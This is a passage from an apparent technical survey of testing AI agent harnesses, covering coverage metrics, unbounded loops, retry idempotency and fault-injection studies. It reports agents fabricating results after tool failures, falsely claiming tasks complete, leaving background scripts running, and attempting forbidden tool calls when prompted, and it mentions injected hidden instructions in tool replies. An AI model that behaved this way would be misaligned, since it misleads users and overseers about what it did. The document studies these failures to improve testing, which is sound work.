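With the small model GPT-5-mini and two hours per project, HarnessTester raised branch coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 25 percentage points. Without the contract instructions and the lookups, the gain was about half as large. This comparison is better evidence that valid test situations matter than the one between Kimi Code and OpenClaw, because both versions used the same projects and model. The share of fully covered orchestration decisions in the sample rose from 14% to about 42%.

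Two hours made little difference to the largest project. In OpenClaw, the new tests detected only 185 more planted bugs out of nearly 47,000.

The researchers then tried HarnessTester on 250 real bugs that the existing tests had missed and that developers of the ten agents had already fixed. For each bug, they gave HarnessTester the faulty version and specified which function or class to test, but not what was wrong. A generated test counted only if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one, and the researchers then checked by hand that it had exposed the right bug.

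| Method | Bugs detected (of 250) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 |
| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 |
| Best general-purpose test generators | 2 | 0 |

HarnessTester did far better than the alternatives and cost about $1.80 per bug detected. It still missed 83% of the bugs after being told where to look, so a clean result from such a tool is weak evidence that the code is sound.

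Some false alarms came from situations that the harness rules out. One test passed an internet address in square brackets to a function that only receives addresses in a standard form. Tests with malformed tool calls can go wrong in the same way. If a test passes the bad call directly to a function deep inside the harness, it may report a failure that could never happen. The test should instead insert the call where real model output enters the harness, so that earlier checks can handle it.

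Given 100 functions in each code base, HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in current releases, 88 of them previously unreported. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time the paper appeared. The number of bugs wasn't closely related to coverage. HarnessTester found five in Kimi Code, which has the highest coverage, and 16 in RD-Agent, which has the lowest, but only seven in GPT Researcher, whose tests reach 11% of the branches.

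### Coverage of tools, handoffs and paths

Measuring branch coverage requires access to the harness's code. Other measures use the record of what an agent did, and some also apply to behaviour that no single line of code controls. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) proposes measures for systems in which several agents share the work. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes measures that also apply to a single agent.

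| Measure | What it counts | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | Outcomes of decisions in the code | Cases for which the code has no branch |
| Tools | Available tools used at least once | Unusual arguments |
| Allowed tool connections | Permitted pairs of agent and tool that a test triggered | Wrong results from the tool |
| Forbidden tool connections | Forbidden pairs that a test tried to trigger | Other requests that would lead to the call |
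| Handoffs | Declared transfers from one agent to another | Transfers that nobody declared |
| Paths | Different sequences of actions | Different arguments in the same sequence |
| Boundary values | Smallest and largest values of each tool's parameters | Faulty combinations of ordinary values |

Kahani and Bagherzadeh illustrate their measures with an airline customer service system. One agent receives all requests and passes them to an agent for general questions or an agent for seat changes. Each of these two has one tool that the other agents must not use, and both can hand the customer back to the first agent. This gives 13 items to test: three agents, two allowed tool connections, four forbidden tool connections and four handoffs.

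For each item, a language model writes a customer request that should trigger it but doesn't name the tool or agent. If the record of the run shows that the request did not trigger the item, the model gets up to four more attempts. In one system, an agent was supposed to hand over customers who preferred Spanish. It answered the first three requests itself and handed the customer over only when the fourth asked for either a reply in Spanish or to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish.

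Across ten systems, the test requests triggered 45 of 65 allowed tool connections and 31 of 41 handoffs. Most misses involved either agents with overlapping roles or tools several handoffs away from the starting agent. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, to write the requests and run the agents, and ran the experiment only once. A missed connection may therefore reflect a poorly written request as much as a problem in the system.

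Forbidden connections need separate tests, because an agent that doesn't use a forbidden tool may never have had a reason to. The researchers wrote requests designed to make agents break the rules, and agents attempted 23 of the 248 forbidden calls. The test setup recorded and refused these attempts. Five attempts without a violation are only weak evidence that the other 225 restrictions would hold.

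These measures don't include forbidden handoffs. In a Codex bug from Chen and colleagues' collection, a helper agent inherited the main agent's history, acted as if it were the main agent and began creating helpers of its own. A test suite could cover every declared handoff without testing whether a helper can create other helpers.

Bhardwaj's path coverage divides the number of different action sequences observed by an estimate of how many exist. The estimate is one that ecologists use for the total number of species:

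estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of different sequences observed, *f*₁ the number that occurred exactly once and *f*₂ the number that occurred exactly twice. Suppose 100 runs contain 40 different sequences, of which 24 occurred once and 8 occurred twice. The estimated total is 40 + 576/16, or 76, so path coverage is 40/76, or 53%. If the next run produces a new sequence, the estimate rises to about 80 and coverage falls to 51%, because another sequence seen only once raises the estimate of how many remain unseen.

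The formula suits agents that choose among a few short routes. When a coding agent makes 31 tool calls per run, almost every run may have its own sequence. If no sequence occurs exactly twice, *f*₂ is zero and the formula doesn't work. A team could group similar actions, but the coverage figure would then depend on how it grouped them.

Bhardwaj expects test suites with higher coverage to find more faults, but *AgentAssay* reports neither coverage scores for its experiments nor how many faults they found at different coverage levels. For now, these measures are most useful for listing what a trial left untested.

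### Lines that run without a check

Like SWE-bench's tests, a harness's tests can execute a line without checking its result. For example, a test could send `{"file": "setup.py"}` to `handle_read` and check only that the program didn't crash. That test would execute the second error branch, but it would still pass if someone replaced the error message with an empty string.

To measure this weakness, a program plants bugs one at a time with mechanical edits, as PROBE did on SWE-bench, and runs the tests after each one. The mutation score is the share of these bugs that the tests detect. Of every 100 bugs planted in the ten agents' model-dependent code, the tests detected about 34, executed 26 without detecting them and never executed 38. The tests detected slightly more than half of the planted bugs they executed.

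The mutation score can also reverse a comparison based on coverage. SWE-agent's tests execute 45% of lines and Browser Use's execute 28%, yet the two suites detect almost the same share of planted bugs. Failing to check results is a serious gap in an agent's tests because many agent failures produce no error message. In 108 of Chen and colleagues' 255 reports, the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result. Mutation scores somewhat understate a test suite's quality, since some planted changes have no effect a test could detect.

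Bhardwaj extends the method to the rest of the agent by making changes such as deleting an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool, replacing the model or cutting the context short. A real model's results vary between runs even without a change, so a change counts as detected only if the difference is statistically significant, which takes many runs. With a scripted model, one run is enough to detect a planted bug in the harness.

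Neither branch coverage nor a mutation score can reveal code that a developer forgot to write. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, replaces passwords and other secrets with a placeholder before it saves a record of its work. Its function for lists masks secrets in strings, sends dictionaries (sets of named values) to another function and leaves everything else unchanged. A test with a string, a dictionary and a number executes all three outcomes, and with careful checks it could detect every bug planted there. But a list inside another list also counts as "everything else", so the agent saved any secret inside it unmasked. HarnessTester found the fault by putting an invented password in a nested list and searching the saved file for it. A missing loop limit is the same kind of fault, because a coverage report has no branch to mark as untested.

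## Loops and retries without limits in agent projects

Developers have to examine the loops themselves to find missing limits. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which a program can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent with no effective limit.

Agents normally repeat steps, such as editing a file, running the tests and editing again after each new failure. Hou and colleagues count a loop as a failure only if nothing guarantees that it will stop and it can keep reaching costly operations or adding to stored data. Their definition depends on what the program allows, so a loop can count as a failure even if it ends after two rounds in every run of a trial.

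### A loop that only the model can end

The project bisheng contains a function for calling models from the company Moonshot, which can request web searches. It works as follows:

1. The harness sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model replies and gives a reason for stopping. If the reply requests a tool, the reason is `tool_calls`.
3. If the requested tool is web search, the harness appends the request and a tool message to the conversation.
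4. Because the reason was `tool_calls`, the harness returns to step 1 with the longer conversation.

The loop ends normally only when the model returns a different stop reason. The function has no search limit or time limit. If the model requests only some other tool, a `break` statement ends the inner loop over the tool requests but not the outer loop. The harness then resends the same conversation without any message that the request failed.

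Costs rise quickly because every round resends the whole conversation. If it starts with *h* tokens and each round adds *s*, the total sent in *n* rounds is

total = *nh* + *sn*(*n* − 1)/2

If a conversation starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each round, the harness sends a total of 65,000 tokens over ten rounds and about 5.2 million over a hundred. Eventually the conversation would exceed the context window, the most text the model can process at once. With a 200,000-token window, that would take about 200 rounds and a total of 20 million tokens sent. If the harness kept resending the same conversation without adding to it, the conversation would never reach even this limit.

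### Limits that miss the repeated path

In an agent limited to ten steps, a call to this function counts as one step but can make any number of model calls. A timeout on each request doesn't limit the total either, since every request may finish promptly.

A limit on an inner loop can also fail to stop an outer one. If an agent is limited to ten steps but an evaluator rejects its work and restarts it, each new attempt gets another ten steps, so the evaluator's loop needs its own limit.

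Even a limit in the right loop can miss one of the paths through it:

```python
steps = 0
while steps < 100:
    reply = call_model(history)
    if reply.is_empty:
        history.append("Please give an answer.")
        continue
    steps += 1
    if reply.is_final:
        return reply
    run_tools(reply, history)
```

When an agent loop handles an empty reply with `continue`, it skips the line that counts the step, so a model that returns only empty replies never reaches the limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes this mistake in its catalogue of harness faults, which is based largely on building a harness called Crewroom. A test with one empty reply would execute the `continue` branch and pass. To expose the fault, a developer could lower the limit to three, script four empty replies and check that the harness stops after the third.

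Some repetition happens outside the agent's loop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that file for staleness. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. A limit on the agent's steps can't stop such scripts, because they keep running after the agent has finished.

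In another test, the researchers told two agents to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A limit on steps per reply would not have ended it, and at that rate a spending limit might have taken a long time to do so.

### IAL-Scan's search of 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find unlimited loops in Python code without running it. It has three stages:

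1. It translates the code into a common set of facts, such as where loops occur, which calls reach a model or tool, what data grows between rounds and which limits exist. It has rules for eight agent frameworks, because a framework can create a loop from a project's settings even if the project's own code contains no `while` statement.
2. It connects these facts in a graph that shows which operations can lead to which others.
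3. It searches the graph for cycles, discards harmless ones such as code that reads results page by page, and checks whether a limit covers each remaining cycle. In bisheng, it finds the exit from the loop but doesn't count it as a limit, because the exit depends on the model's output.

These stages found 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model then filtered out apparent false alarms, leaving 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six loops had limits in places that were hard to detect, such as a framework's default settings.

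| What repeats | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflow steps | 9 |
| Messages that start further processing | 7 |
| Restarts, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and, if it can't interpret the reply, asks again, with no limit on the number of retries. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop for empty replies and adds a corrective message to the conversation each time. Both loops may work well for months if the model usually gives a usable answer, then retry indefinitely after a model update changes the format of its replies.

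The researchers confirmed the failures by reading the code, so the results show that limits were missing, but not how often the loops run out of control in real use.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, but IAL-Scan missed some failures. The main comparison lists no misses for IAL-Scan because it counts only the 68 failures that IAL-Scan found. The researchers also examined 239 places that IAL-Scan had not flagged but a coding agent or direct prompts to a language model had, and confirmed seven more failures. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known failures, or 91%.

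The true share is probably lower. The other methods had time limits and examined only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. Nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed failures.

The language-model filter also varies from run to run. In three runs, the first stages produced the same 340 candidates, but the final reports included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A team checking its own project could avoid this variation by reading every candidate, since there were only about 1.3 per affected project.

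### Loops that make no progress

IAL-Scan excludes loops in which an agent keeps acting but makes no progress, unless the fault is visible in the program's structure. Such a loop can occur even when a limit is set, in which case it wastes every round up to that limit.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a repeated step as one where an agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result as before. In one example, an agent had to find groups of online servers and mark each server it visited. It searched three times without marking the server it had found, so each search returned the same server.

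This definition is easy to check automatically, but it would flag an agent that is sensibly waiting for a long build and miss one that makes a slightly different useless edit each time. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a monitor that first applies a simple rule and then shows a language model the agent's last 24 actions. The model looks for signs of progress, such as different errors or new hypotheses, and should call the agent stuck only when the repetition is clear. Such a monitor can save money, but it may be wrong, so the loop still needs a fixed limit.

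### Tests for a limit of three retries

With a limit of three retries, the harness may make four calls, the original and three more. A developer can test this with a stand-in for the service that fails a chosen number of times and then succeeds. The most useful cases lie on either side of the limit:

| Scripted failures | Correct result | If the harness allows only two retries | If it allows four retries |
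|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Success after 1 call | Success after 1 call | Success after 1 call |
| 1 | Success after 2 calls | Success after 2 calls | Success after 2 calls |
| 3 | Success after 4 calls | Stops after 3 calls | Success after 4 calls |
| 4 | Stops after 4 calls | Stops after 3 calls | Success after 5 calls |

The first two cases confirm that retries work at all, but both faulty versions pass them. The case with three failures detects a harness that stops too early, and only the case with four failures detects one that retries too often. That case requires a stand-in that can answer a fifth call.

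The stand-in should count the calls itself, because the harness's own count may be wrong. In Joshi's harness, one part tried each request three times and another part ran that process six times, so an overloaded service received 18 requests. The screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10", and the log recorded three attempts.

The test should also check that the harness records a specific stopping reason after four failures, such as "retry limit reached". If the harness records the run as completed, nobody will know to repeat the work. The recorded cost must include failed calls that the provider charges for. If each call sends 10,000 tokens and the provider charges for all four, the harness should record 40,000 tokens.

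The test can use a simulated clock, as in the test for Claude Code's caching bug, so the waits between retries needn't slow it down.

Each kind of failure may need its own test cases. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code retries most temporary failures up to ten times, but only twice when a reply announces a tool call without containing one, and at most once when a response stalls. A test of the first limit doesn't check the other two. The number of agents sharing a service also matters, because a hundred agents that each make one request and retry it three times can send 400 requests to a service that is already failing.

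Scripted failures reach much more of a harness's code than ordinary use does. Joshi placed a marker before each of the 62 exits from the function that runs Crewroom's main loop. A set of 65 general scenarios reached 16 of the exits, while 150 scripted failure cases reached 61. This result comes from one developer's harness, but it fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that tests seldom reach error recovery.

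### Writes that happen twice

A failed call may still have taken effect. Suppose an agent asks a service to add a comment to a bug report, and the service adds it but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The harness gets a timeout, just as it would if the service had never received the request. If the harness retries, the report gets a second comment.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a report's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not. A service can make a non-idempotent operation safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness sends with the original request and every retry. If the service has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the original result and does nothing else.

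The retry test should therefore include failures in which the stand-in completes the write and then drops the reply:

| Lost replies | Calls | Comments without a key | Comments with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the last case, the harness gives up even though the comment exists. It should report the outcome as unknown, because a user who reads "failed" may add the comment again.

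Checking for the comment before retrying works if the first request has finished, but if that request is still on its way, the harness finds no comment and sends another request, and both comments appear. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one write unless request delays have a known limit.

Li tested agents on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. The share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write accepted a key. All the remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, so a test should check that every attempt carries the same key. Automatic retries hidden from the model reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%.

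The test should look for duplicates in the stand-in's record of completed writes. In 90% of the runs where an agent caused a duplicate, the agent reported at the end that the task was complete.

Retrying a request to the model can cause duplicates too, because the new reply may ask for the same action again. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the connection fails after the model has finished writing a tool call, Claude Code runs that call and continues from the result instead of resending the request. A developer can test a rule like this by dropping the connection once just before the tool call starts and once just after it ends.

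### Limits reached mid-action, long histories and resumed sessions

A limit can take effect in the middle of an action. Suppose a command would write a file after ten seconds, but the harness allows it only three. A test of the limit should wait longer than ten seconds and then check whether the file exists. In one mode of Joshi's harness, a command with a three-second limit kept running after the harness had reported a timeout, finished its work, and held up the run for 45 seconds. A test that checked only for the timeout message would have passed.

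If the model requests several actions and the limit takes effect after the first, the harness should record the others as not run, so that every request in the history has a result.

A second test covers a history that outgrows the context window. The harness usually summarises the older part and tries again, but the shorter version may still be too long. Joshi suggests using a stand-in that rejects the conversation as too long four times, and checking that the harness resends it three times and then stops with an explanation. Earlier versions of Claude Code could keep sending requests that still didn't fit until they ran out of retries. The test should also check that the summary keeps the user's instructions, because a limit such as "try this at most three times" may be lost if it appears only in the conversation.

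To test a resumed session, the harness should be stopped after a write has happened but before the result has been recorded. Joshi's harness records each such action before it begins, so after a restart it can detect that the action may have happened. It then sends the model the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Without that record, the agent would probably repeat the work. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, includes sessions that can't resume and agents that lose their progress among its categories.

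### Generated sequences of events

Each of these tests covers a situation a developer has thought of, but some faults occur only with an unusual combination of events. In property-based testing, the developer writes a rule that must always hold, and a program generates many sequences of events and checks the rule after each one.

In the comment example, the rule could be that one request to add a comment leads to at most four calls and at most one comment. The generator chooses among four events: the service succeeds, it rejects the call, it adds the comment but loses the reply, or the harness restarts.

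If the harness keeps its retry count only in memory, a restart resets it to zero. The four retry cases still pass because none includes a restart, and a test with one failure and one restart passes too. The fault appears only when the first four calls fail and a restart comes after the first, second or third failure. The harness then makes a fifth call, which breaks the rule even if that call succeeds. If all four events are equally likely, about 3.5% of random six-event sequences lead to a fifth call. A test with 200 random sequences has a 99.9% chance of including at least one that does, and it needs no calls to a real model.

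The generator can reveal this fault only if the developer has put restarts on its list of events.

Because the sequences are random, the next round of testing may not repeat the one that exposed a fault. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), which applies the method to software for running agents, checks 15 rules with 3,300 generated cases in a full run. The software's developers also save important failing cases as permanent tests that every later version must pass.

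## How agents respond to injected tool failures

Tests of loops and retries can use a scripted model because they check the harness. To find out what a real model does when a tool fails, evaluators keep the model and break the tool. This is called fault injection, and for agents it usually works as follows:

1. A program called an injector sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts every tool call.
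2. The injector compares the call with a schedule, which might specify a timeout on the second call to the test runner. If the schedule includes random choices, a fixed seed for the random numbers makes them repeatable.
3. If a fault is due, the injector delays or withholds the reply, replaces it with an error, or alters the real reply. Otherwise the call and the reply pass through unchanged.
4. The injector logs each fault in a separate record, as *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes, and evaluators compare that record with what the agent did next.

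A repeatable schedule doesn't make the whole test repeatable, because the agent may make different calls the second time.

### Loud and quiet faults

A loud fault produces an error message or no reply at all. A quiet fault produces a reply that looks normal but has wrong, outdated or missing content. Faults of both sorts can be temporary or lasting, and *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests agents on all four combinations. In coding work they might look like this:

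| | Temporary | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | A package server times out once | The agent has no permission to write to a folder |
| Quiet | A search returns half of its matches once | A cache keeps returning an old version of a file |

An agent can handle a single timeout by retrying. Retrying doesn't fix a missing permission, so the agent has to find another way or report the problem. With a quiet fault, the agent must first notice that something is wrong.

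### AgentCheck's record, replay and intervene cycle

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a tool that lets developers break one reply while keeping the others the same. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. The cycle has three stages:

1. **Record.** The agent does a task with its real tools. AgentCheck saves every reply, along with the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call.
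2. **Replay.** The agent does the task again. When a call matches a saved one, AgentCheck returns the saved reply, except for one reply that it alters. If the agent reacts by making new calls, those go to the real tools.
3. **Intervene.** The developer adds a remedy, such as automatic retries, and repeats the task with the same fault. AgentCheck reports whether the checks that failed before now pass.

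In one scenario, an agent based on Llama 3.3 had to check whether the schedule for a recurring job was valid. In the recorded run, the checking tool confirmed that it was. When AgentCheck made that call time out, the agent still reported that the schedule was valid, although it had received no result. With automatic retries, the second call succeeded, so the agent had a result to report.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types, such as timeouts and server errors, affect tool execution. Another four affect data quality, making replies outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The other four are security faults, such as a reply that contains hidden instructions.

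| Agent | Tool execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same result in two harnesses) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Together, the agents passed 92% of the tool-execution scenarios but only 48% of the data-quality ones. In one data-quality scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

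An agent can pass a timeout scenario without finishing the task. It passes if it says that the tool failed and doesn't invent a result.

### What retries repaired

Mazumder and Lia then tried several remedies on the Llama agent, the weakest of the five. Automatic retries raised its passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its passes on outdated data fell from 4 to 3. The retry code responds to errors, and an outdated reply doesn't contain one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) therefore argues for matching the remedy to the fault, for example by retrying after a timeout but fetching fresh data when the context is stale.

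Retries also raised passes on permission denials from 3 to 10, but this gain reflects the test's design more than the value of retrying. AgentCheck alters only one reply, so the second attempt succeeds. A real permission error normally lasts until someone changes the permission.

With only ten scenarios per fault type, small changes mean little. Without any remedy, the Llama agent passed eight server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only five in the baseline for the remedies. It then passed all ten with a filter against hidden instructions, which has no obvious connection with server errors. The improvement on timeouts is probably too large to be luck, but an agent that passes all ten scenarios could still have a failure rate of up to 26%.

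### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models did 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a trading platform. Each run with an injected fault had only one: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible but wrong value. Another language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem.

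Agents reported a problem after 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool call had worked, so some of the apparent successes on quiet faults may have been false alarms. Kraishan told two of the models to check every result, but this made no measurable difference.

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model and task. After a quiet fault, 60.4% of runs recovered. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the fault may have had little effect on the final state. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, to 39.9%.

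A wrong value can affect the agent's answer even when it doesn't affect the final state. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the answers. Their testbed, RetryRealistic, gives agents real files, a restricted shell, small databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, four agents gave the correct answer 46% of the time, failed honestly 37% of the time and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact 17% of the time. The last figure ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the smallest Llama model.

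Incomplete data caused the most fabrication. When a tool returned only part of its data, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 15% when the agent lacked permission. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing only the content of the faulty reply. Partial data led to fabrication in 35% of runs, compared with 16% for a message that the data was unavailable.

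Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not when a tool returned partial data, because an agent that adds up half the rows doesn't detect that its total is fabricated. A supervisor model, combined with code that compared the agents' answers with the tool outputs, reduced overall fabrication from 17% to 11%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%, because the wrong total matches the rows the agent received.

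*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) also suggests that diagnosis is the main difficulty. After an agent failed, the evaluators either told it what was wrong with its tools or gave it ten more rounds without a hint. GPT-5.4 mini reached 84% accuracy with the hint and 52% with the extra rounds.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often and recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without written reasoning, and fabrication rose from 17% to 26% without it. Both results can be true because separately trained models may differ in many other ways. The second experiment is the better test of whether a given agent should reason before it acts.

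An agent can also use a wrong value without ignoring evidence against it, because it may not have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected a fault in which a tool confirmed a change to a flight booking but didn't save it. Agents acted on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those runs, and they never saw it in 57. The lesson from most of these runs is that agents should check whether a change took effect. Removing a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again increased acceptance of the false confirmation from 76 of 115 to all 115.

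### Why results differ so much between studies

Estimates of the harm from tool faults range from slight to severe. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found that agents still completed 96% of runs with a mixture of faults. *UndoBench* (2026) reports that success fell from 84% without faults to 39% with them. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), the average quality score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10.

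Much of the difference between Gupta's result and that of Iannillo and colleagues probably comes from how long the faults last. Gupta's injector gives each call a separate 17.5% chance of a fault, so a second attempt usually works. Iannillo and colleagues' MCP-Injector mostly produces lasting faults. Once one begins, every later tool call in the run fails or returns bad data, so retrying doesn't help.

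The agents that Iannillo and colleagues tested still completed between 88% and 97% of runs with faults, depending on the model and harness, so a developer who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

Iannillo and colleagues tested two models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and found no sign that the larger one kept more of its normal score under faults. However, the margin of error was wide, and both models came from the same family.

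ReliabilityBench is a small test batch, with 20 tasks and two runs per setting. Under rate limits, 93.75% of runs succeeded, compared with 98.75% under timeouts, and Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs and could easily be chance. Kraishan's 374 runs with a quiet fault come from only 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for how often agents noticed the fault is 46% to 71%.

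### Planned faults that never happened

An injector can break a call only if the agent makes it. In all of the larger studies, some of the runs that were supposed to have a fault did not have one:

| Study | Tasks | Runs with a planned fault | Fault never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 24 | 1,536 | 226 (15%) |
| Iannillo and colleagues | 25 | 450 | 55 (12%) |
| Kaynar and colleagues | 30 | 2,100 | 118 (6%) |

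In Kraishan's study, timeouts could affect any tool and occurred in 99% of runs. A missing tool had an effect only if the agent tried to use it, which happened in 71% of runs. In 29 of Iannillo and colleagues' 55 runs, the agent didn't call any tool. One agent did unit conversions from memory, so it never encountered the injected fault, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

An injected fault can fire without changing the data an agent receives. Kaynar and colleagues planned 324 runs with a partial-data fault. The fault fired in 307 of them, but in 84 of those the reply contained nothing the injector could remove, for instance because it was a single row, so the agent received damaged data in only 223 runs. The 38% fabrication rate covers all 324. If none of the unaffected runs ended in fabrication, the rate among the 223 would be 56%.

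Counting runs in which the fault never fired as successes makes an agent look more robust than it is. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded these runs, the drop in the score grew from 60% to 67%. But excluding them may skew the sample toward harder tasks, because it leaves only runs in which the agent chose to use the broken tool. Evaluators should therefore report both figures. They should also have the test check, at the end of each run, that the fault fired and that the agent received a changed reply, because a run that fails this check provides no evidence about the fault.

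### How faults accumulate over a run

The formula for the chance of seeing a failure in a trial also applies to the steps of a single run. If each step independently has a probability *r* of a fault, the chance of at least one fault in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is 65% for ten steps at 10% per step. Coding agents often take more than ten steps, and the average was 31 tool calls in the ten-run experiment on SWE-bench Verified.

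| Fault rate per step | Chance of a fault in 10 steps | Chance of a fault in 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Even an agent that recovers from most faults can often fail on long runs. If faults occur at a share *r* of steps, the agent recovers from a share *s* of them, and every other fault ruins the run, the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *r*(1 − *s*))^*n*. The simpler of Gupta's two agent designs recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81%. With that recovery rate and faults at 10% of steps, 82% of ten-step runs would get through, but only 55% of 31-step runs.

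Real faults often come in clusters, which the formula ignores. If a server is down for one whole day in ten, about 10% of short runs are affected, rather than 65%, but every call to the server fails in those runs.

One fault can also have effects later in the run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system where several agents write software together. The average run took 48 seconds longer, compared with about one second longer in a simple two-agent workflow. The median increase in ChatDev was only 14 seconds, and some of the added time could be ordinary variation between runs.

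### Injected faults and real ones

Evaluators usually choose the faults by hand. Iannillo and colleagues instead based theirs on 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of MCP tools. A language model found 14,829 failures there, 70% of them explicit errors. Because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears on the second attempt, and can't report a silent fault they didn't notice, the researchers describe their mix of faults as a stress test.

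The details of a fault can be unrealistic even when its type is common. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) runs agents against a real copy of GitLab, a code-hosting platform, and injects errors either before a change takes effect or after GitLab has saved it. The paper acknowledges that GitLab itself would not necessarily produce those errors.

Timing is another difference. In Kraishan's experiment, 42% of the faults occurred at the first or second step, when the agent had little work to lose. A connection that fails after three hours of editing may require a different kind of recovery.

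The frequency of faults is often just a setting in the injector, and the mix of faults that occurs can differ from the planned mix. Intermittent faults, which come and go, made up 8% of Iannillo and colleagues' plan but 0.3% of the faults that occurred, because a lasting fault fires again on every call. We can therefore learn almost nothing about intermittent faults from their results.

For these reasons, a pass rate under injection is not a forecast of how often an agent will fail in real use. It measures only *f*, the chance of failure once a trigger occurs. A forecast for *N* real runs also needs *q*, the chance that the trigger occurs in real use, for every type of fault:

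expected failures = *N* × (*q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + …)

Suppose the migration team's agent handles faults like the Llama agent in AgentCheck, and that 4% of its 10,000 runs meet a timeout and 0.5% meet outdated data. The agent fails on 70% of timeouts and 60% of outdated replies, so the team can expect 280 + 30 = 310 failures. With retries, it fails on none of the timeouts and 70% of the outdated replies, which leaves 35 failures. In AgentCheck's 20 scenarios for these two faults, retries reduce the failure rate from 65% to 35%. The test correctly shows that retries help, but its 65% failure rate is far above the 3.1% expected across the team's runs. It also understates the benefit, because retries reduce the team's expected failures by 89%, compared with 46% in the test.

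The team could use the logs of ordinary runs to estimate how often timeouts occur. Cases of outdated data are harder to count because they leave no error in the log.

### Tool failures in coding work

Most of these experiments involve bookings, customer records or general questions rather than code, but coding agents face similar faults. *RepoLaunch* (2026) analyzes failed runs on real repositories and lists cases in which important commands such as tests timed out, so the agent could not verify its edits.

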